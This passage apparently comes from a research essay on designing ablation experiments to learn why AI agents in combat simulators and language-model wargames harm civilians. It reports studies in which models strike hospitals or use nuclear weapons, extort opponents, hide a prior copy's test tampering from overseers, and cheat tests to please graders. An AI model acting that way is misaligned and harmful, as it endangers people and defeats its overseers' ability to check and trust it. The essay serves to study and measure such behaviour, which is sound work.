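| Manipulation | It changes something another player cares about, and that player's response helps the agent | The garrison leaves to carry out the wounded |
| Signalling | It conveys something the agent knows, and the other player acts on it | Heavy fire in the market convinces the garrison that this is the main attack, and it withdraws |
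| Revealing-denying | It controls what another player can find out | With the shopkeeper dead, the garrison gets no warning |

In the worked game, the payoff the agent loses by sparing civilians, the material gain and any direct reward for harm are all direct effects. The gain through the opponent's reaction, $c$, can come from any of the other three patterns, although the game included only manipulation.

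Pfeffer and Gal's result assumes that no player bases its choices on information irrelevant to its own utility. A garrison that reacts to casualties out of habit breaks this assumption and can create an incentive that the four patterns don't cover.

The patterns can also help an experimenter decide where to look. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extends them to games in which players are unsure which game they are playing. In its example, an intelligence agency may contain two traitors, and the patterns show which members would have a reason to falsify a report and which facts they would falsify. If the utilities are known, an analyst can calculate how much a particular lie would be worth. Simulators have explicit scoring rules, so an experimenter could estimate each gain from harm in the same way before testing any agent.

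### Deleting a gain and granting it regardless

The experimenter can make harm useless while leaving the civilians vulnerable, either by removing the gain that harm brings or by giving the agent that gain whether or not anyone is hurt.

For the obstacle-clearing agent, the market road is 3 points worse than the detour, but the cleared mines are worth 7, so the strike is worth 4 and the detour 0. To delete the gain, the experimenter makes people too light to trigger the mines, which lowers the strike to −3 and leaves the detour at 0. To grant the gain without a strike, the experimenter clears the mines before the column sets out, which leaves the strike at 4 and raises the detour to 7. The detour is 3 points better in both cases, so the agent should take it. As in the worked game, the indifferent and directly rewarded agents should keep striking.

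| What harm does | Delete the gain | Grant the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sets off mines | People are too light to trigger them | The mines are already gone |
| Opens a blocked road | Abandoned carts keep it blocked | A lane runs through the crowd |
| Exposes defenders | Smoke hides them once the crowd has fled | The column always knows where they are |
| Silences a witness | A drone reports the column anyway | The telephones are dead |
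| Draws off the garrison | The garrison never leaves | The garrison always leaves |

The two methods can lead to different behaviour. If carts keep the street blocked, an agent that had been shooting people to clear it should take the ring road. If there is already a lane through the crowd, the same agent should drive down it without firing. An experimenter who recorded only the choice of road would see the agent enter the market as before and miss that it had stopped shooting. A forced surrender is difficult to grant, because if the garrison always surrenders there is no battle to observe.

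Each method also changes how hard the battle is. Suppose a win is worth 100 points, and an indifferent agent wins 54% of the time by the market road and 50% by the ring road. If the garrison always leaves, those figures might rise to 98% and 97%. The market road's lead would then shrink from 4 points to 1, and under the noisy-choice formula used for the free-sparing test (with $\tau=1$), the agent's rate of striking would fall from 98% to 73%. That drop would make it look as though the agent had wanted the diversion. Deleting the gain can instead make the battle too hard. If the column can hardly ever take a fully guarded bridge, neither road is much better than the other.

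A third method falls between deleting the gain and always granting it. The garrison leaves in a random half of battles, whatever happens in the market. The diversion then adds 3.5 points on average to each road, so the detour is still 3 points better and the coercive agent should take it. If deleting, granting and randomizing the gain all change the agent's behaviour in the same way, a change in difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

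The edits can have side effects. Civilians made too light to trigger mines survive the run to the bridge and may then block the last stretch of road. Smoke that hides the defenders also spoils their aim. The experimenter can measure these effects by sending a scripted column that never fires on civilians down both roads before and after the edit. If the column's scores change by more than the intended gain, the edit has had a side effect.

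### The Gathering experiment

Nobody seems to have removed or added these gains in a combat simulator with civilians. In the nearest early experiment, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017) trained pairs of agents in Gathering, a much simpler game about collecting apples on a small grid. Each apple earns 1 point and grows back after a set time. A player can fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only possible reason to do it is competition over the apples.

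The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps in the different versions and measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or tagged players stayed out for a long time, and were less aggressive where apples were plentiful or tagged players returned quickly. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When aggression changed later, it almost always increased.

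Shortening the removal time nearly eliminates the gain from attacking, because a rival who returns at once leaves few extra apples behind. Making apples plentiful nearly gives the agent that gain without an attack. At the highest abundance, apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, so each agent had all it could use whether or not the rival was there, and agents did not learn to attack.

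Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more readily, probably because an agent benefits from tagging only afterwards, when it can collect apples undisturbed. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more, because they could learn to hit a moving rival, which is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, two wolves got a larger reward for catching prey together. Larger networks made agents more cooperative in this game, because hunting together was harder to learn than hunting alone.

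A retrained column that spares the market may have had no reason to attack, or it may have been unable to discover one. At Leibo and colleagues' usual discount factor of 0.99, a reward 50 steps later keeps about 61% of its value. At the 0.93 that Black and Darken used for their combat agents, it keeps less than 3%, so a diversion rewarded only after 50 decisions would barely affect training. An experimenter who finds no instrumental incentive should repeat the test with a larger network and a higher discount factor.

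The targets in Gathering were rivals who took apples and could fire back. When Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones, most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which greed and fear both push a player to attack. An agent could gain the rival's apples by attacking and risked being removed if it didn't. A longer removal time increases both the gain from tagging a rival and the loss from being tagged, so the rise in aggression may partly reflect self-defence. Civilians do not compete for the bridge and cannot shoot, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how agents would treat them. The experiment does show that agents can learn to attack without any reward for attacking, and that they attack less when they gain less from it.

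In Harvest, a related game, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking can ruin a field for everyone. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), earlier studies found that agents first stripped the field, and that harvesting later became sustainable because some agents shut others out with a beam like Gathering's, without any agent learning restraint. A combat experiment could mislead in the same way if it reported only a good overall outcome, such as a short battle, and did not count attacks.

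In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs for a ten-player version of Gathering and revise them three times. When the models were given only the average reward, they wrote elaborate combat routines. When they were also given measures of equality, sustainability and peace, their programs divided the map into territories and did not attack. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the groups collected 4.58 apples per step under reward alone and 4.59 under the extra measures. All ten players ran the same program, and the combat routines mostly wasted the players' time. Attacks alone therefore do not prove that there is an incentive to attack.

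In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two language-model agents side by side with little energy and no way to find more. An agent that ran out died, and an agent that attacked killed the other and took its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%, and the two Claude models in none. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7%, although an attack still gained it just as much energy. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials for each. The victims were again rivals for survival. Letting agents kill without taking energy would help show whether they attacked for the energy.

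### What the opponent cares about

Manipulation requires two paths in the diagram. One runs from the agent's action through the opponent's decision to the agent's utility. The other runs from the agent's action to the opponent's utility without passing through that decision. In the market battle, the column's score improves when soldiers leave the bridge, and the garrison cares about the wounded whatever it decides. Changing the garrison's reward can cut the second path. The column can still hurt people and the soldiers can still leave the bridge, but the soldiers no longer have a reason to leave.

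Suppose the garrison's reward is

$$R=100H-wD$$

where $H$ is its chance of holding the bridge, $D$ is the number of civilian deaths and $w$ is the weight it gives each death. Carrying out the wounded saves 10 lives but lowers the chance of holding the bridge by 7 percentage points. The garrison should go when $10w$ is more than 7, that is, when $w$ is above 0.7. An experimenter who lowers $w$ in steps from 1 to 0 should see the coercive agent switch to the detour at about 0.7, once both sides have adapted. The indifferent agent's behaviour should not change at any weight. If the garrison could help the wounded without weakening its defence, the trip would need a small cost to avoid a tie at a weight of 0.

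Research on civil wars suggests where manipulation is most likely. In Uppsala University's *Why rebel groups attack civilians* (2008), Lisa Hultman explains that rebels are usually too weak to defeat government forces and may attack civilians to press the government for concessions. Her *Attacks on Civilians in Civil War* (2012) examined rebel groups in conflicts from 1989 to 2004 and found that they targeted more civilians when fighting a democratic or semi-democratic government. The proposed reason is that such governments seem especially vulnerable to attacks on the people they answer to. Democracies differ from other governments in many ways, but a simulator can change $w$ alone. A good setting for the test would have a column too weak to take the bridge by force facing a garrison that puts a high weight on the townspeople.

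The opponent's reaction can also hurt the attacker. *Do Terrorists Win?* (2016), a study of rebel groups in civil wars, concludes that terrorism helps the groups survive, but that indiscriminate attacks on civilians weaken them militarily on balance and do not advance their larger political goals. A simulated garrison might also fight harder after a massacre. The gain $c$ would then be negative, and removing the garrison's stake would make striking more attractive. A rise in strikes after this ablation would mean that expected retaliation had been deterring the agent.

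The results can also be misleading when the agent uses civilians as human shields. A column parked among the stalls is safe only while the defenders are unwilling to hit civilians. If the experimenter sets $w$ to 0, the column no longer has a reason to be there, but the defenders open fire and more civilians may die at first. The experimenter should therefore measure how long the column stays near the crowd as well as how many people die.

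Threats are even easier to miss, because a successful threat may leave nobody hurt. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that if AI agents can make credible commitments to build trust, they may also be able to make credible threats, which enable extortion. A simulated column might aim its guns at the market and wait for the commander to give up the bridge. To detect this, the experimenter has to record where the guns point and any messages the column sends.

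### Games that are only won or lost

If the garrison is rewarded only for holding the bridge, and the civilians don't affect who holds it, there is no path from their deaths to the garrison's utility. By Antos and Pfeffer's definition, the column then cannot manipulate the garrison. A garrison that plays well ignores the casualties, because by leaving the bridge it would lose exactly as much as the column gained. The column also couldn't extort a surrender, because losing the bridge is already the worst thing that can happen to the garrison.

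An experimenter who trains both sides only to win should therefore not expect coercive agents in such a world, even if the same training might produce them against an enemy that cares about civilians.

Civilians can still matter in a win-or-lose game if they affect the result. They might repair the bridge or warn the garrison, or the rules might make a side lose once 50 of its civilians have died. The garrison then has a stake in them even though its reward has no term for civilians. Since there is no weight to set to 0, the experimenter has to change the rules of the simulation to remove that stake, for instance by dropping the 50-death limit.

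### Changing the opponent

The most reliable way to remove the stake is to script the garrison with rules that take no account of the civilians. But a script that ignores the market also ignores gunfire there. The column could then approach unnoticed, which would make the market road a better route for a reason unrelated to the civilians. A better script would let the garrison hear the shots without knowing whether they hit anyone.

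Changing the reward of a learning opponent removes less, because the garrison stops caring about civilians but may still learn something useful from casualties. *Twisting Arms and Sending Messages*, a study of terrorist tactics in civil war, argues that attacks can communicate a group's goals and resolve when there is widespread uncertainty about them. A garrison that does not know whether it faces a feint or the main attack might take a massacre as a sign of the main attack and withdraw, even with $w=0$. The experimenter can test for this by telling the garrison from the start which force is coming. If the column then stops striking, it had probably been using the deaths as a signal.

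To retrain an opponent, the experimenter could proceed in four steps:

1. Make two copies of the garrison's network. Set $w$ to 0 for one and leave it unchanged for the other.
2. Train both for the same time against columns that attack the market in about half of battles, so that each copy often encounters casualties.
3. Stage accidents that wound civilians without the column's involvement, and measure how often each copy leaves the bridge.
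4. Send a scripted column down both roads through an empty town, to check that the two copies defend them equally well.

The fourth step is necessary because more training may have taught one copy to guard the ring road better, which would change how much it gives up by sparing civilians.

The agent must then be able to learn about the change. The experimenter can retrain it against each copy of the garrison, or train it against many garrisons that place different weights on civilians, with a visible sign of the weight, such as the parked ambulances. Variety in training should also help the agent cope with unfamiliar towns. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents in four games on between 1 and 10,000 levels and tested them on 100 new ones. Agents trained on more levels did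 better on the new ones, though often slightly worse on those they had trained on. Training with a more diverse set of other players helped in some games but not in all.

An agent might also work out during a battle what kind of garrison it faces. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), an agent trained against a pool of simple opponents quickly adapted to whichever one it met. A column with the same ability would not need a visible sign of the garrison's type, but it might have to hurt a few civilians and watch whether the garrison leaves the bridge. A coercive agent might attack once, see that nobody leaves, and then stop, so the experimenter should count early strikes separately from later ones.

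### When the opponent reacts from habit

Setting the opponent's weight on civilians to 0 may not change its behaviour. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) shows that if an agent already knows the rule by which its opponent acts, the opponent's utility is irrelevant to the agent's best response. Changing the opponent's reward can therefore affect the agent's best choice only by changing what the opponent does.

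Their example is a firm that cannot tell hard-working applicants from lazy ones and sees only whether they went to university. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone), the firm hires every graduate and 80% of everyone else. If a lottery then decides who goes to university, a degree no longer reveals anything about the applicant, and a firm that knows about the lottery does best to hire everyone. A firm that kept its old rule would reject a fifth of non-graduates for no reason. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, makes the same point about supply chains, where the effect of a disruption at one company depends on how the others adapt and whether they know about it.

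A garrison can also keep following an outdated rule. The coercive agent gives up 3 points by taking the market road and gains 7 if the soldiers leave. If they still leave in a fraction $r$ of battles with casualties, striking gives the agent an average advantage of $7r-3$, so it should keep striking as long as $r$ is above about 43%. The last column of the table uses the same noisy-choice formula as before, with $\tau=1$.

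| How often the garrison still reacts | Advantage of striking | Expected rate of striking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 98% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30% | −0.9 | 29% |
| 0% | −3 | 5% |

Suppose retraining with $w=0$ reduces the garrison's reaction only to 60%, and the retrained column still attacks the market in 77% of battles. The diversion is still the column's only reason to strike, and the column has adapted correctly to the garrison it faces. An experimenter who assumed that the new reward had removed the stake would wrongly conclude that the column struck mainly for some other reason, and might look for mines.

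This failure is especially likely if the garrison rarely meets casualties during retraining, because the habit then lowers its average reward too little for training to correct it. Training both sides together can make this worse, because the column attacks less often as the garrison's reaction weakens, so the garrison gets fewer chances to unlearn the rest of the habit.

The staged accidents in the third step would reveal the problem before anyone retrains the column. If the garrison leaves more often after an accident than in matched battles without one, it still has a stake, whatever its reward. The experimenter can then train the garrison for longer, with more casualties, or replace it with a script.

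Freezing the opponent's network does not replace this check, because a frozen opponent can still adapt its play within an episode. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a new agent trained only against such an opponent learned to extort it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that accounted for their opponents' learning likewise pushed simpler learners into unfair cooperation. A frozen garrison might learn during a battle that leaving the bridge makes the shelling stop, and a column could exploit this even if the garrison put no weight on civilian lives.

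In the 2026 experiment, two of these extorting agents both became more cooperative when trained against each other. So if an experimenter retrains the column and the garrison together, the column might stop attacking because of how the two sides influenced each other rather than because the garrison lost its stake. To rule out this explanation, the experimenter could finish training the garrison first and keep its network fixed while the column learns, though the column could still exploit any reactions the garrison has within a battle.

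## Ablations on language-model agents in simulated wars

A trained combat network can learn that the garrison has stopped reacting to casualties only through further training or by attacking and observing the result. An experimenter can describe the change to a language model in its briefing. If told that the defenders have separate medical teams, the model can infer that wounding people in the market won't draw soldiers off the bridge, and it can choose the other road on its first turn. For any change described in the briefing, a language model with fixed weights is therefore closer to a policy oracle than a frozen combat network is.

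However, an edit can change how the model interprets its task as well as its incentives. In an ordinary simulator, a programmer can change the effects of harm without changing what the agent observes. For a language model, much of the world exists only as text in the prompt, so a sentence that removes an incentive also provides new evidence about what the user wants and whether the exercise is a test. GPT-4's refusal to translate the C-4 instructions for someone who already knew how to make the explosive was an example.

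Many language-model wargames also award no points, so the model has to infer from its role how much victory, time and lives are worth. The experimenter can't calculate the advantage of a strike as they could in the worked game, and has to estimate it from how often the model strikes.

### Strikes on civilians in a fictional air war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall measured how often language models choose civilian targets. In his simulation, a state called Oceana attacks its neighbour Eastland with missiles and aircraft, and four other states decide how to respond. One model plays all six governments for 14 days. Each day, every government reads a summary of events so far, sends messages, and chooses up to three actions from a menu of 30. A "world model" then writes a short account of the consequences.

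Half of the options on the menu are strikes. Five hit military targets such as airbases, five hit dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five hit purely civilian targets such as hospitals. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
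| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Chance of a civilian strike on each of the last five days | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

A simulation can contain up to 252 actions besides messages, so civilian strikes were rare even for LLaMA-3.1. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models did not differ clearly in dual-use strikes.

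To measure severity, Drinkall gives each dual-use and civilian target a casualty value, the average number of civilians killed in three of the deadliest attacks on that kind of target between 2015 and 2024. The values run from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, though the paper gives a refugee camp 86 in one place and 64 in another. The idea comes from US military practice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians reportedly needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. The average value per strike was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five.

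This average can fall while expected deaths rise. A government that bombs one residential city has an average of 221. If it then destroys ten bridges, total expected deaths rise to 271 but the average drops to about 25. Military targets have no casualty value, so the measure leaves out civilian deaths near an airbase, which are the most likely to be side effects.

The benchmark shows that the models chose to harm civilians, because the menu states the harm. The entry for the refugee camp, for example, lists "extensive civilian harm". But the benchmark can't show why they chose it. A government might bomb a hospital to force a surrender or to avenge an attack on its own cities, or the model might just be working through a menu full of strikes. Drinkall acknowledges that the number of strikes on offer may have encouraged aggression. The counts also combine all six governments, so they don't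 distinguish strikes by Oceana, which started the war, from strikes by Eastland, which is defending itself.

The menu describes a military benefit for every dual-use target (destroying a bridge delays troops) but none for the civilian targets. A model that bombs a hospital for military advantage must therefore be relying on its own assumptions about war. The menu also omits casualty figures, so a model that picks a railway station (value 30) over a bridge (value 5) does so without being told that the choice adds 25 deaths.

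The increase in harm toward the end is also ambiguous. It could occur because the war has had longer to escalate, or because the agents are responding to the approaching end, since every prompt states what day it is out of 14.

Drinkall did isolate one feature of the scenario, the region. The opening sentence of the initial briefing placed the war in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and the rest of the briefing, including the invented country names, stayed the same. Region had no clear effect on civilian strikes, but it did affect some dual-use strikes. Gemini-2.5 made 82% more of them in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. An experimenter could vary incentives the same way, by changing one sentence of the briefing at a time.

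### A matched set of edits

Nobody seems to have done this for civilian harm in a scenario like Drinkall's, so the experiment described here is a proposal. The experimenter first has to add a choice in which harming civilians has a definite use and sparing them has a definite disadvantage. Suppose Oceana wants to stop the trains that supply Eastland's army. It can bomb the railway station in a town, bomb an isolated junction, or do neither. Four sentences in the briefing describe what is at stake.

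| Feature | Original sentence | Edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | About 4,000 civilians live around the station. | No civilians live around the station. |
| Material gain | Crowds fleeing the station would block the road that Eastland's reinforcements use. | Crowds fleeing the station would avoid the road that Eastland's reinforcements use. |
| Opponent's stake | Eastland's government makes concessions when many civilians die. | Eastland's government makes no concessions when many civilians die. |
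| Cost of sparing | Bombing the junction would stop the trains equally well but take two more aircraft. | Bombing the junction would stop the trains equally well and take one aircraft fewer. |

Three of the ablations need one edit each. The ablation that makes harm useless needs two, one to the sentence about the road and one to the sentence about concessions. The two versions of each edited sentence have similar wording. Both versions of the first sentence mention civilians, so the word alone can't explain a difference in behavior. The sentences about crowds and concessions state general rules, so they remain true when nobody lives near the station.

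In the original briefing, bombing the station saves aircraft, blocks a road and brings concessions. More than one of these benefits may be enough on its own to make the agent bomb it, so the experimenter should repeat the other edits in a briefing where attacking the junction loses fewer aircraft, as in the worked game. Choosing the original or edited version of each of the four sentences gives 16 possible briefings.

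Ablations are best run partway through a simulated war. The experimenter can save the full text of a simulation on day 10, change one sentence, and sample Oceana's next decision many times. Starting on day 1 would often leave no civilian strikes to reduce. Gemini-2.5, for example, chose none in the first four days.

If the simulation continues after that decision, other models can undo the edit. Drinkall's world model has to describe effects such as diplomatic shifts and public sentiment. After a strike on the station, it might write that grieving families are pressing Eastland's government to negotiate, which restores the incentive the experimenter removed. The language model playing Eastland's government may also make concessions to save lives, regardless of Oceana's briefing. The experimenter would have to make the same change in all three prompts and then check, as with the retrained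 garrison, that Eastland no longer reacts to civilian deaths.

The edited sentence might also fail to change how the model playing Oceana predicts Eastland will act, because its training data includes a great deal about governments under bombardment. After the decision, the experimenter can give a separate copy of the model each briefing and ask what Eastland would do if many civilians died. If the answers are the same for both briefings, the edit has failed, and the experimenter cannot use the strike rates to judge the effect of the incentive.

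A harder problem is that stating an incentive in a briefing can backfire. The original sentence about concessions comes close to recommending that Oceana kill civilians. A model trained to avoid harm might take it as a warning sign and spare the station, but bomb it when the ablation makes the sentence innocuous. Removing the incentive would then increase the harm, even if the model would have exploited the incentive had it noticed it on its own.

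### Objectives, menus and deadlines

One recent wargame, which its designers described in the national security publication War on the Rocks, changed the objective given to AI players. The players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, through a border crisis. At first they set their own agendas, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided escalation, this time without the demonstrations. Finally, the designers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

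The causal definition of an incentive would predict this, since an explicit objective gives Red something to achieve through violence. But telling Red to settle the dispute on its own terms may also have signalled that the designers expected force. Testing a third objective, reaching an agreement that both governments sign, would help separate these explanations. This objective is just as explicit, but a nuclear strike would not obviously help Red achieve it. If the violence disappears, having an explicit objective was not enough to cause it.

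In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found much more escalation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

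The Red and Blue game's designers suggest that escalation depends on a game's objectives. They were responding to an essay by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame escalation on training text full of coercive strategy and deterrence theory. But the designers warn that their three cases, with only a few runs each, cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and they do not know which mattered. It began without specified goals, and players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu.

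The designers could separate the effects of an explicit objective and a menu by testing four versions of one game: with both, with only the objective, with only the menu, and with neither. They would need to run each version many times with several models. As they point out, repeating a game with one model measures that model precisely, including any bias it has in every run.

Payne's results suggest that the model matters as well as the game. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and in 17% of those without one, and its win rate was 75% with a deadline and 0% without. Claude's typical peak of escalation was about the same with or without a deadline. Objectives and training might also interact, if a model given an objective tends to choose methods that appeared often in its training data.

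The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from that of the scenario. Payne acknowledges this but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would show which is right, and would help explain why Drinkall's agents harmed more civilians near the end.

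Payne's simulator occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent accidents. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action. Researchers looking for an agent's reasons should therefore analyse its choices, not the events that followed. Escalation is also only a rough guide to civilian harm. GPT-5.2 described one of its two original choices, a set of nuclear strikes, as "strictly limited to military targets", but the escalation ladder doesn't record who would have died.

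### Model forensics

An experimenter studying a hospital strike in Drinkall's simulation would have to choose which of many sentences to edit. Aditya and Gerson propose a procedure for such cases, called model forensics. The investigator first reads the model's step-by-step reasoning for hypotheses about its motives, then tests each one by changing the prompt or the environment. Because nobody knows the model's true motives, the investigator also checks whether different kinds of evidence agree.

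In one investigation, researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to improve an email asking investors for money. Files from the company seeking funding showed that its main client was using its product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

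The model's reasoning mentioned ethics, the law, the investors and the company's reputation. It also often noted that nobody was checking its work. The researchers edited the files and instructions to test these possible influences.

| Version | Emails with a warning |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The instructions don't mention that the work is unsupervised | 51% |
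| The files say that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The files say that everything is lawful | 56% |
| The company operates in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several edits combined | About 3% |

Changing the ethical content had the largest effect of these edits, but no single edit stopped the warnings. Moving the company to Sweden lowered the warning rate by only 6 points at first, but lowered it from 19% to 3% after the researchers had removed several other reasons for a warning. Overdetermined harm should produce the same pattern in a combat experiment.

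The model's own explanations were less consistent. It cited protecting investors every time it had to justify its changes to the email, and ethical concerns in 84% of cases. When it had to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which matches the edits. Open-ended explanations from a simulated commander could similarly include every acceptable reason without showing which one mattered. Explanations from Drinkall's agents would show even less, because their instructions limit reported reasoning to fewer than 30 words.

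Large effects also take far fewer runs to detect than small ones. An experimenter needs about 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 65% to 35%, but about 460 for a drop from 65% to 56%.

Aditya and Gerson consider edits their most effective way to test a hypothesis, but ask how an investigator can know what an edit has changed. This is hard to know when the edit changes an email's recipient. Given the same surveillance material, the model added warnings to 88% of emails to the board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. The researchers conclude that the model added the warnings to protect people with money at stake. But the rate for landlords may also be low because a warning about surveillance seems out of place in an email to a landlord.

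The legal edit raised a similar question. In a variant where the surveillance helped displace people for building projects, a general statement that everything was lawful cut the rate from 62% to 33%, while one citing specific laws cut it only to 46%. If the edit had worked just by persuading the model that the project was legal, the more detailed statement should have been at least as effective, and the researchers aren't sure why it wasn't.

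In their other main case, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making a test too easy, to keep AI out of autonomous weapons. R1 then hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead. R1 might have wanted to act consistently with its earlier copy, or it might just have trusted the copy's note more. The researchers rejected the second explanation because R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%).

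They then repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier copy while R1 was reasoning, which lowered the rate of deception to 33.0%. This supports their explanation, but the drop was much smaller than the one from changing the note's author. Some of that larger effect may have come from reasoning that R1 did not write down, or from something else that differed between the notes. For example, the earlier copy had said how it answered the question about tampering, and R1 may have imitated that answer.

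### Whether the model takes the war as real

Any edit to a simulated battlefield can also affect whether the model believes it is real. Drinkall prompts agents to treat their decisions as having real consequences for human lives, but also tells them that the decisions will affect "simulated resources", so a model might reasonably conclude that nobody can get hurt. According to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, the evaluation firm Vals found in tests published in November 2026 that models' willingness to identify military targets can depend heavily on whether they believe a scene is real.

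GPT-4o attacked the agent it was competing with for energy much less often when Masumori and Ikegami presented the situation as a game, so an experimenter can't assume that a model will be more violent in a war it treats as fictional. The safest approach is to use the same framing in every version of the briefing, then repeat all the versions under a second framing. If removing the opponent's stake lowers the rate of strikes by a similar amount under both framings, the result doesn't depend on whether the model treats the war as real.

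Aditya and Gerson distinguish between a model that notices its setting is artificial and one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour to suit. The first is less of a problem, because a model that hasn't worked out what the test measures has no clear way to tailor its behaviour to it. Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. The researchers still excluded them from the analysis.

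In a combat experiment, the model should mention the possibility of a test about equally often with the original and edited briefings. If it suspects a test in 5% of runs when civilians live around the station and in 30% when the briefing says that nobody does, the suspicion could explain a change in its strikes. Counting mentions won't catch a model that suspects a test without writing it down, which is one reason to also look at its internal activity.

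### Changing a belief without changing the briefing

Researchers can also avoid making a model suspicious by leaving the incentive out of the prompt. Højmark and colleagues instead used invented documents to change o3's beliefs about its grader, partly because the claims were false and often implausible, so a model would probably disbelieve them in a prompt. A capable model may also recognize a stated preference as a test. When a prompt set the grader's wishes against the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

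Changing one belief at a time turned out to be unreliable, because models drew conclusions about other people's wishes too. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents which claimed that European law preferred a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership must want that style too. This is why their method sets the grader against another authority, such as the developer, and compares two copies with opposite beliefs. For a coding style $f$, the measure is

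$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where the first term is how often a copy uses style $f$ after learning that the grader ($G$) prefers it and the developer ($D$) prefers the alternative. The second term is the same rate for the copy with the opposite beliefs. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. For their main results, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

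They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. They also tested versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for reward. These shifted by an average of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model.

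The same approach could vary an incentive in a simulated war. One copy of the model would read invented histories in which Eastland's government gives in after heavy civilian losses but not after losing airbases. A second copy would read histories in which the reverse is true. Both would then play Oceana with the same briefing, which omits what makes Eastland give in. If the first copy bombs residential areas more often, the model's choice of targets depends on what it believes civilian deaths would achieve.

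The difference could also arise because the second copy finds airbases more attractive, so a third copy should read histories in which Eastland never gives in. If there is no difference, the model may be indifferent, or it may not have recalled the histories when it chose its targets. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some of their environments even after they adjusted the training to improve it.

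A model playing Oceana may also strike for a reason outside the war. If it believes that graders reward quick victories, it might bomb a city to earn a good score, whatever it thinks the bombing would do to Eastland's government. It could then keep striking after an edit removes Eastland's stake, and the strikes would look like indifference. The experimenter could test for this with the same method, replacing the two coding styles with quick victories and restraint. If the copy whose grader rewards quick victories bombs cities more often, the model is probably trying to please its grader.

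## Confounds, controls and how far a result carries

Suppose an experimenter stops the garrison from reacting to casualties, and the column's attacks on the market fall from 40% of battles to 20%. The coercive explanation predicts this fall, but the column may also attack less because the new scene confuses it, because it meets fewer civilians, or because it fights worse in general. An unchanged attack rate can also mislead, and the habits of frozen policies are only one reason.

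### What else an ablation changes

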